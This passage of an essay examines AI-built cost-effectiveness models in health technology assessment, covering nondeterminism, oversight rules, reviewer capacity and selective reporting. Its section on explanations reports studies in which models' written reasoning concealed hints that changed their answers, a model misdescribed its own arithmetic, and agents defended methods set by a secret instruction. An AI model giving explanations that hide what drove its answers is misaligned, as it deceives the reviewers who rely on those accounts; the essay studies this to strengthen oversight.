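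Generating the code again with the same language model tests how much the specification leaves open. If ten new scripts all give an ICER near £25,764, the specification probably settles the main choices, although all ten could contain the same misreading. If three of the ten give £42,050, the language model is probably filling a gap in different ways, and somebody should decide how long the drug's effect lasts.

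Results can change again, and may get worse, after the supplier updates the language model. In NICE's trial with Estima Scientific, the tool's totals were further from the published model's with Claude Sonnet 3.7 than with the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. But NICE reports that the newer version came closest on three simpler models that Estima chose itself. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because there were so few runs. Suppliers also withdraw old versions, after which nobody can repeat the original work.

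A company therefore can't promise that an agency will be able to regenerate its model two years later, but a funding decision doesn't depend on regenerating it. If NICE asks for a change, the company should edit the frozen script instead of generating a new one, and show which lines it altered.

### Why a temperature of zero is not enough

To write the next token, a language model gives every candidate a score. The temperature, T, controls how much the choice depends on chance. A token with score s gets a probability proportional to e^(s/T). Suppose a formula could continue with "rate", which scores 2.0, or "probability", which scores 1.9, and nothing else is likely. The model writes "rate" 52% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 73% at 0.1. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, so the model should write "rate" every time.

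However, the scores themselves can vary slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. A calculator that keeps four digits would round 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 would still give 1,000. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Suppliers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add. These tiny differences can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores ranks higher, and the rest of the script then builds on a different token.

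Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When he changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculations, all 1,000 answers were the same, although they took longer to produce. A company that rents a language model from a supplier can't make that change itself.

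NICE's principles recommend setting the temperature and the seed, which is the starting point for the random draws. Setting the seed makes the draws repeat but doesn't prevent small changes in the scores. NICE also suggests asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer. This works well for a single number, such as a hazard ratio in a trial report, but is hard to do with scripts of 1,500 lines. Setting the temperature and seed doesn't make the answer on any one run more likely to be right, though taking the majority answer across runs might.

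### Whether an AI's explanation is its real reason

Suppose a language model writes a cancer model with three health states and explains that the trial data can't support a fourth. That may be a good reason, but it may have had nothing to do with the choice. The language model might have written three states anyway because most cancer models in its training data have three. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

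A model's explanation can differ from how it actually reached its answer, even for simple arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

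Newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

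Developers have since replaced both models, and the hints were easy to use without any visible working. The evaluator METR used more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model could use a hint only by working through it in writing, its reasoning almost always showed that it had used the hint. Written reasoning is therefore probably more informative about a long calculation than about the choice between three and four health states, which a language model can make without writing anything down.

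Explanations from newer AI can mislead too. In Anthropic's farm experiment, the agents argued for methods picked at random in a secret instruction.

A team can test a language model's explanation by removing the stated reason. If the explanation for using three health states was a shortage of data for a fourth, the team could tell the language model that those data are plentiful and ask it to design the decision model again several times. If it still nearly always uses three states, the shortage probably didn't determine the choice.

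### Whether the real reason matters

A committee might reply that it needs a good reason for a choice and doesn't care where the choice came from. People are also poor at explaining themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They said it was better made, and almost all denied that its position had influenced them. Nobody would reject a human-built model because its author couldn't fully explain how the idea arose.

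This reply is right for many choices. If the trial report gives a hazard ratio of 0.5, it doesn't matter how the language model found it. If three health states fit the data and a fourth would barely change the ICER, the committee can accept three.

The reply fails when someone has selected among defensible choices by looking at the results. Suppose a model involves five choices, each between two reasonable options, one of which lowers the ICER by 5%. A company that takes the favourable option every time gets 0.95⁵ × £25,764, or about £19,900, and can honestly justify each choice. If it had chosen without regard to the results, all five choices would have favoured it only about one time in 32. To detect this selection, the assessment group needs to know which alternatives the company ran and what results they gave.

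The history also matters when new evidence arrives. If the team chose three states because nobody had data on a fourth, it should reconsider once a registry publishes such data. If it chose three because clinicians saw no difference in care between the third and fourth states, the new data may not matter. A justification written only to satisfy the committee may not show which reason the team had.

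In both cases, the useful record covers what people and software did, including the options they tried. The committee does not need a faithful account of the language model's internal reasoning.

### What agencies and ISPOR ask for

NICE's position statement, *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024), asks companies to declare their use of AI, explain why they chose it and report what people contributed. They should also validate the work, present the results and describe any risks they found. AI should support people, not replace them, and the company remains accountable for everything it submits.

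NICE has changed the text of its position statement without issuing a formal revision. One online copy still has the version number 1.0 and the date 15 August 2024, although it cites work from 2025 and recommends ISPOR's ELEVATE-GenAI guideline. NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, another copy of the main provisions, doesn't mention ELEVATE-GenAI. A company that says only that it followed the position statement has therefore not identified which text it used. Leaving out a software version causes the same problem.

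NICE's *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, its delivery plan for 2026/27, promises a replacement by March 2027, in the form of a framework of best practice for AI in evidence generation. The plan also says that NICE believes industry already uses AI in several parts of HTA. As of October 2025, NICE had not knowingly received a company's economic model built with generative AI. It may have received one without knowing, because finished code doesn't show who or what wrote it, and NICE largely depends on companies to declare their use of AI.

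The 19 principles from NICE's HTA Lab are more detailed but only advisory, and NICE will not treat the Lab's reports as relevant to future decisions. They cover when to use AI, accountability, transparency, technical standards, ethics and training. Several would make errors easier to find. Under these, companies should decide in advance how to measure performance, including error rates and the time people spend, and compare the results with typical human error rates. They should also record which AI version and prompt produced each output.

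While AI-built models are still new, NICE's principles also suggest considering a standard model alongside the AI-assisted one. Comparing the two is a strong check if different people build them. But building both takes up most of the time AI saves, so few companies would want to do it for long.

In *ELEVATE-GenAI*, Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues (2025) list ten areas that researchers should report on, such as the AI version, accuracy, reproducibility and privacy. They acknowledge that exact replication may be impossible even with open models. An optional score gives each area three points if the study reports it clearly or it does not apply, two if the report is ambiguous and one if there is no report. In their trial of the guideline, Reason and colleagues' study of GPT-4 reported seven areas clearly, one ambiguously and two not at all, which gives 25 points out of 30. The score measures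 only how complete the reporting is, so a study that clearly reported many errors in its decision model could still get all 30 points.

Canada's Drug Agency's *Position Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adopts all of NICE's positions with small changes, so its agreement with NICE is not independent support. The agency, formerly CADTH, also says companies should use AI only when they have adequately mitigated the risks. In July 2026 it published more specific guidance on using AI to extract information from patient records. According to McCool, in *Canada's Drug Agency issues guidance on AI-generated real-world evidence for HTA*, the agency wants active oversight throughout the work rather than "cursory sign off" at the end, and wants companies to consider how extraction errors could affect the analysis. This guidance could apply to a decision model's inputs, but it doesn't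 cover building the model.

The demands differ in how much they do about errors:

| Demand | Source | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the use of AI | NICE, Canada's Drug Agency | None directly, but it tells assessors where to look |
| Remain accountable | NICE, Canada's Drug Agency | None directly, but it gives the company a reason to check |
| Keep a capable person involved | NICE, Canada's Drug Agency | Depends on what the person checks |
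| Validate the work and present the results | NICE, Canada's Drug Agency | Finds errors that the chosen checks can reveal |
| Build a standard model as well | NICE's principles | Finds many errors, if the builders work independently |
| Log omitted data sources | NICE's principles | Makes selective use of evidence easier to spot |
| Report the AI version, prompts and settings | Fleurence and colleagues | Helps people trace an error once they have found it |

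Accountability can still reduce risk if assessors are likely to find errors. Suppose a company's model has a 10% chance of containing a serious error that a thorough £20,000 check would find, and the company would lose £500,000 if the assessment group found the error instead. If the group finds half of such errors, skipping the check costs the company £25,000 on average, so the check is worth paying for. If the group finds only a fifth, the average cost is £10,000, and the company saves money by not checking. The company has even less incentive to check for errors that make its drug look better, because it gains if nobody notices them.

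### Green's case against relying on oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. It argues that the policies can also do harm by making flawed tools seem acceptable. An agency can answer any objection to a tool by pointing out that a person has the final say, and when the tool fails, that person takes the blame instead of the agency or the supplier.

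HTA shows some signs of this problem. NICE concluded that human oversight was essential in all three of its 2025 trials of AI. But it did not record how many hours people spent on oversight or estimate in its report how many errors they would normally catch. Without such figures, it is easy to promise "a capable and informed human in the loop".

Green, however, was mainly concerned with tools that advise officials on decisions about individual people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Those officials often have little time and can't see how the tool works. An assessment group has weeks to examine a working model and its code, and it has a duty to criticise the company's case. Rules on AI also give it a reason to demand the records. Banning AI would not produce error-free models either, as NICE's 2017 appraisals show.

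This defence is convincing for errors that the group can find by recalculating or checking a source. It is much weaker for choices about the model's structure, where a reviewer may have nothing to compare the model with. Requiring an expert to approve the health states could therefore have the effect Green describes, making a doubtful choice look safe because somebody signed it.

Green proposes requiring an agency to show that a tool is suitable, and that the planned oversight works, before using it. The public could then review the agency's case. NICE has suggested a mock appraisal in which its usual assessors examine an AI-assisted submission. If somebody planted realistic errors in that submission, NICE would learn how many its assessors find. It would have to repeat the exercise from time to time, because newer language models may make different errors.

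### What to ask for as proof

An assessor can ask for evidence that oversight changed the model or would have caught its errors:

| Company's claim | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "We reviewed the code" | A signature | A dated list of faults, with the ICER before and after each correction |
| "Our reviewers are capable" | Their job titles | The share of planted errors they found in a similar model |
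| "Clinicians chose the assumptions" | Minutes recording that they agreed | What they wrote before seeing the AI's proposal, and any later changes |
| "The inputs are correct" | A list of references | The source passage for each number |

The assessor should also check a random sample, since the company may have prepared its best examples. If 20 randomly chosen inputs are all correct, the assessor can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the model's inputs are wrong. If 60 are chosen and all are correct, that limit falls to about 5%. One wrong input may justify sending the whole list back. The assessor should check the inputs that most affect the ICER separately, because a random sample may miss them.

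A review log that lists no errors is hard to interpret, because either the model was sound or nobody looked closely. Planting errors in the model can help distinguish these cases. Suppose the reviewers find about 60% of the planted errors. If the model also had five real errors that were equally easy to find, the chance of missing them all would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so a log with no real errors would be strong evidence against that many errors. If the reviewers find only 10% of the planted errors, that chance rises to 59%, and the same log is only weak evidence.

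## When models outnumber the people who can review them

Somebody has to examine the logs, sources and test results that a company sends with its model, and language models speed up this review much less than they speed up building models. The blogger at Healthy Uncertainty used a $30 Claude subscription to rebuild the myasthenia gravis model in 20 minutes. Twelve people had worked on the original, and such projects usually take months and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the rebuilt model's QALY gain was less than a third of the published one, and it takes an expert to notice that and find out why.

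Estima Scientific reported that preparing the inputs for its tool takes under half an hour, and in NICE's trial the tool ran for 24 minutes. One person would need about two working days to read the resulting code at the recommended pace.

AI can also speed up parts of the review. *A Model Explainer Agent to Reduce the Comprehension Burden on HTA Assessors* (2026) describes a tool that explains an unfamiliar model and traces each explanation to a cell or a passage in the documents. It cut the time needed to become familiar with a rare-disease model from about 8 hours to 1.5, and the time needed to draft questions for the company by about 70%. The test used only one simulated model, and no HTA body has evaluated the tool yet. *The use of exploratory analyses* (Kaltenthaler, Carroll and colleagues, 2016) examines the extra analyses that NICE's assessment groups may run. AI should make these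 faster to program, but somebody still has to decide which ones are worth running.

### A similar bottleneck in science

Scientists report a similar shift. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in Britain and the United States. On average, respondents said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

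The survey relied on participants' own estimates and recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that it also did not measure whether the untested hypotheses were any good. A quarter of the scientists had a smaller backlog than before, so faster production does not always increase the backlog.

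Codreanu expects fields that can test ideas on a computer to gain the most. Decision modelling is only partly such a field. Verification should speed up much more than validation, because a computer can test in seconds whether the code halves a rate or a probability, but nobody can observe whether a drug still works after five years until patients have taken it for that long.

### Whether more models will arrive

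Agencies may not receive many more submissions. A company needs a new medicine and trial results before it can ask for an appraisal, and cheaper modelling doesn't provide either of them.

At first, the extra work may come from more scenarios, subgroups and revised versions within each appraisal. Models may also come from groups that could not previously afford them, such as small medical device makers. The blogger at Healthy Uncertainty warns that people who know too little about health economics can now produce a model, be assured by an AI that it works, and send it to agencies.

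HTA bodies have little spare capacity for this. In December 2025, NICE (2025) told its board that its main target for medicines, to publish 60% of final guidance within 240 days of inviting the parties to take part, was at risk. NICE still expected to meet it, and its timeliness had improved by 17 percentage points in a year. But it called its targets for other health technologies unachievable under the current process. In an answer about eczema treatments, the British government also acknowledged that capacity constraints at NICE had contributed to delays (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*).

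Other countries report similar problems. A panel discussion in *Rethinking the role of health technology assessment* described staffing shortages at HTA agencies, and experts interviewed for *Health technology assessment system in Switzerland* called a lack of trained people a major barrier. Drug companies said much the same about the Greek committee in *Strengthening health technology assessment in Greece*, though they have an interest in faster decisions.

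The European Union's joint clinical assessments may add to reviewers' workload for now. *The European Union’s Health Technology Assessment Regulation (EU-HTA R) Will Prosper* argues that national bodies will have to read the joint report and still review the clinical evidence behind it. *Preparing for the EU HTA Regulation* predicts that the Netherlands will need more statisticians, but that the workload will fall in the long run as countries use each other's reports.

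### Four reviewers and 400 models

These accounts don't include the hours that assessors spend on each model, so this example uses only assumed figures. An agency has four reviewers, who together have 6,000 hours a year to examine models. Each model contains 7 errors that a reviewer could find, and a review of t hours finds a share 1 − e^(−t/30) of them, so a 15-hour review finds 39%, a 30-hour review finds 63% and a 60-hour review finds 86%.

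| Models a year | Time for each model | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 hours | 605 | 95 |
| 400 | 15 hours | 1,102 | 1,698 |
| 400 | 60 hours for 100 models, none for 300 | 605 | 2,195 |

When the number of models quadruples, reviewers miss 18 times as many errors, because there are four times as many errors to find and the share they miss rises from 14% to 61%.

Spreading review time evenly across all the models finds more errors than reading a quarter of them properly, because the first hours on each model are the most productive. This may be too optimistic, because a reviewer may need time to understand a model before finding any errors. If that takes 8 hours, 15-hour reviews of every model miss about 2,220 errors, almost exactly as many as reading only 100 models properly. Cutting the 8 hours to 1.5, as the explainer tool did in its one test, would reduce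 the number of errors the 15-hour reviews miss to about 1,790.

Reviewing each of the 400 models for 60 hours would take 16 reviewers. An AI checker would be cheaper. If 80% of the findable errors were corrected with its help before the reviewers started, they would miss only about 340 in their 15-hour reviews. This is probably the best hope of keeping up with the number of models. The calculation assumes that the remaining errors are no harder to find than the corrected ones, but AI checkers tend to miss wrong but believable values and structural flaws, which people also find hard to spot.

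### Ways to use limited review time

An agency could also change how it uses its reviewers or what it asks of companies. The table shows five such changes for the same 400 models and 6,000 hours, without an AI checker.

| Response | Assumption | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Triage by stakes | 77 hours for each of the 40 most important models, 8 hours for each of the rest | About 1,950 |
| Random audit | 60 hours for each of 20 models, under 13 hours for each of the rest | About 1,765 |
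| Shared reference models | 100 hours for each of 40 shared models, 5 hours for each company's changes | About 750 |
| Proof of checks by companies | Companies remove half the errors before they submit | About 850 |
| Limit on submissions | The agency accepts 100 models and the others wait | About 95 |

Triage misses more errors overall than equal treatment does, but it reduces the number missed in the 40 most important models from about 170 to 21. If an error in one of those models does ten times as much harm as an error elsewhere, total harm falls by about a third. NICE already sets priorities among topics through its Prioritisation Board, which began work in 2024. The board directs effort towards guidance that can have the greatest impact and decides which medicines not to appraise (NICE, 2026).

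It is hard to know the stakes before the review. Suppose the drug in the two-state model cost £7,000 a year. If its effect lasted for life, the ICER would be about £17,700, and a rule that assigns models with low ICERs to a quick check would include this one. If the drug stopped working after five years and patients kept taking it, the ICER would be about £28,900. An agency should therefore sort models by facts that do not come from the model, such as the number of patients and the price.

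Reviewers cannot safely use the quality of a report's writing to prioritise decision models for review. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* reports that a study of more than two million preprints linked the use of language models to 36–60% more manuscripts. Among papers written with AI, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published, the reverse of the traditional pattern.

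A random audit misses only about 70 more errors here than equal treatment does, and the agency learns from it how many errors a typical submission contains. The agency cannot learn this from models it picked because they looked suspicious. It can then see whether AI-built models are getting better or worse.

Audits are a weaker deterrent if they replace ordinary review. The company in the earlier example has a 10% chance of a serious error, would pay £20,000 for a thorough check and would lose £500,000 if assessors found the error. If the agency fully reviews 100 of the 400 models and ignores the rest, it finds about 22% of errors, and skipping the check costs the company about £10,800 on average. If the agency instead spends 15 hours on every model, skipping the check costs about £19,700 on average, almost as much as the check itself. With full audits of only one model in four, the penalty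 would have to be about £925,000 to make the check worthwhile.

Shared reference models do best among the options that turn nobody away. The calculation assumes that the 400 submissions cover 40 diseases and that five of the seven errors arise in parts that a shared model would replace. The agency can then examine those parts once for every ten submissions. A 2011 paper by Haji Ali Afzali and Karnon, included in a NICE reference list, already argued for such models as a way to make funding decisions more consistent.

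About seven errors would remain in the 40 shared models, and each would affect ten submissions, but correcting one would fix all ten. A larger problem is that a structure designed around existing drugs may not suit a drug that works differently. If the agency lets companies depart from the shared model whenever they can justify it, many may do so, which would shrink the saving. The 6,000 hours also don't include building the shared models and keeping them up to date.

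Requiring companies to prove that they have checked their models shifts work from assessors to the companies, which profit from the drug and have more staff. For example, 45 extra hours of competent checking by the company per model would make up for the review time lost when the number of models rose from 100 to 400. But assessors would still have to spend time checking a sample of the companies' evidence, and small companies may struggle with requirements that large ones can meet easily.

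Limiting the number of submissions protects the quality of each review but makes patients wait, and decisions are still made in the meantime. In its answer about eczema treatments, the government said that local NHS commissioners should decide on a medicine when NICE has issued no guidance. Those commissioners may have less evidence and fewer economists than NICE. The limit also doesn't restrict the size of a submission, so a company can put 100 scenarios into one. Limiting late revisions might be more useful, because every new version that arrives after the assessors have started wastes work they have already done.

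### The same error in many submissions

Suppose 120 of the 400 models come from one AI tool, and in 12 of these (10%) the tool halves the yearly probability of death instead of the rate. With 15 hours per model, the reviewers would find the error in about five. Each reviewer would see it once or twice, so it would look like an ordinary slip. The other seven models would pass review with the error.

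Scattered errors partly cancel out across an agency's decisions because some make drugs look better and others worse, but this error always exaggerates the benefit of a drug that prevents deaths. At a £25,000 threshold, the faulty two-state model would justify a price of about £10,420 per patient a year instead of £9,900. If the NHS overpaid by the same amount for ten drugs with 5,000 patients each, the extra cost would be about £26 million a year.

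For HTA this is still a prediction. Experiments show that language models tend to make the same mistakes as each other, but there is no published case of one AI error appearing in several companies' submissions. Errors can already spread in other ways. Companies often develop one global model and adapt it for each country, so a flaw in the original can reach many agencies. Agencies also read each other's work. An analysis of 24,793 assessments, *To What Extent Do Health Technology Assessment Bodies Cross Reference Each Other*, found references to NICE in 4,198 reports from 39 bodies. Mistakes could spread through such references, although a reference does not mean that the second agency copied the first one's conclusion.

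Agencies could detect repeated errors by pooling their records. In the example, a shared log would show that all five errors came from the same tool, and someone could search the other 115 models for the same line of code. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, suggest organising such monitoring by capability, such as summarising text or extracting information, instead of by task. They imagine a hospital that uses a language model for three kinds of summary. Staff occasionally notice missing information in each kind, but too rarely to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports, it sees that the errors occur when the input is too long, and one fix improves all three.

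An HTA agency could likewise log all table-reading errors together, whichever tool made them and whether they affected a utility, a hazard ratio or a price. A log covering only one tool would not reveal a weakness that several tools share because they run on the same language model. Kellogg and colleagues propose that automated systems screen everything and that people examine the cases the systems flag.

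This is a proposal for hospitals, and the example is invented. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that their list of capabilities is incomplete, that people have to check the automated judges regularly and that some high-risk uses still need separate oversight. In HTA, companies would also have to disclose which AI they used and which of its errors they corrected, and they may regard both as commercial secrets. The method works only after reviewers have caught some errors, so it cannot replace the reviewers.

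### Reviewers who have never built a model

Economists have traditionally learned to judge models by building them. At NICE's workshops, participants feared that junior economists would lose this training if AI took over basic tasks. In a survey of 150 scientists by the software company Sapio Sciences, 47% worried that AI would reduce learning and career opportunities for people starting out (Buntz, 2026, *Sapio survey finds 45% of scientists using unauthorized AI tools*).

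Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which draws on a feature in *Nature*, gives an example of how such expertise helps. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student in biochemistry, used Google's Co-Scientist to look for ways to attack a protein involved in most cancers. Before it started, she and a colleague spent almost an hour correcting an error in how it had interpreted the problem: it had treated certain clusters of proteins as the drug, when they were the target. Someone without their training might have let it continue, and all 108 strategies it later produced would have addressed the wrong problem.

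A loss of skill would take years to show. Suppose a country has 40 economists who can assess a complex model, two retire each year, and training takes eight years. If employers halve the number of trainees today, the country will still have 40 such economists in eight years, because people already in training will replace those who retire. The number will then fall by one a year, and reversing the decline would take another eight years.

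This loss is predicted for health economists, but nobody has yet measured it. The closest evidence is White and colleagues' case study of a single analyst who delegated the code. The prediction may also be exaggerated. Juniors who work with AI may see 50 models in the time it once took to build two, and some of what they no longer practise, such as linking worksheets, has little to do with judging a survival curve. It is unclear whether they learn as much from reading models as from building them. Employers could test this by giving juniors trained each way the same model with planted errors.

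In the meantime, firms can have their staff keep practising without AI. The 2025 preprint by Kellogg and colleagues recommends requiring professionals to do important tasks regularly without it, partly because an organisation that has lost the skill cannot switch a faulty system off. For a modelling team, that might mean each junior builds one model a year by hand. This would slow work for a few weeks, so firms competing on speed will be tempted to skip it.

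### The most favourable of many models

If each version of a model takes 15 minutes to build, a company can build 100 in 25 hours. Suppose the ICERs from all the defensible versions of a model follow a bell curve with an average of £28,000 and a standard deviation of £3,000. The table shows the lowest ICER a company could expect to find.

| Versions tried | Expected lowest ICER |
|---|---|
| 1 | £28,000 |
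| 3 | About £25,460 |
| 10 | About £23,380 |
| 100 | About £20,480 |

The calculation assumes the versions are independent. Real versions share most of their inputs and code, so the effect would be smaller, but a reviewer who saw only the submitted version would still not detect it.

The evidence is stronger here than for the other two effects. In the earlier experiment on immigration and welfare, AI agents tended to choose methods that suited the beliefs they had been given. Firms also advertise the ability to try many model structures. In Cencora's *The Transformative Potential of AI in Supporting Health Economic Modeling*, one of the company's economists describes using rapid prototypes to find the best design to "identify and support the value story". Cencora also describes this as a way to balance uncertainty against complexity and to meet payers' expectations, which are legitimate aims.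 How often companies submit the most favourable version of a model is unknown, because agencies rarely see the discarded versions.

Language models can also help the assessors. An assessment group could take the working model that NICE requires, have a language model program 100 variants of it, and see where the company's ICER falls among them. If 95 of the variants give a higher figure, the company would need to explain why its own is lower. This would take days of expert time, because the group would have to choose the variants without favouring a high ICER and check that the new code works. A group with 15 hours for each model could do this only for the few that matter most.
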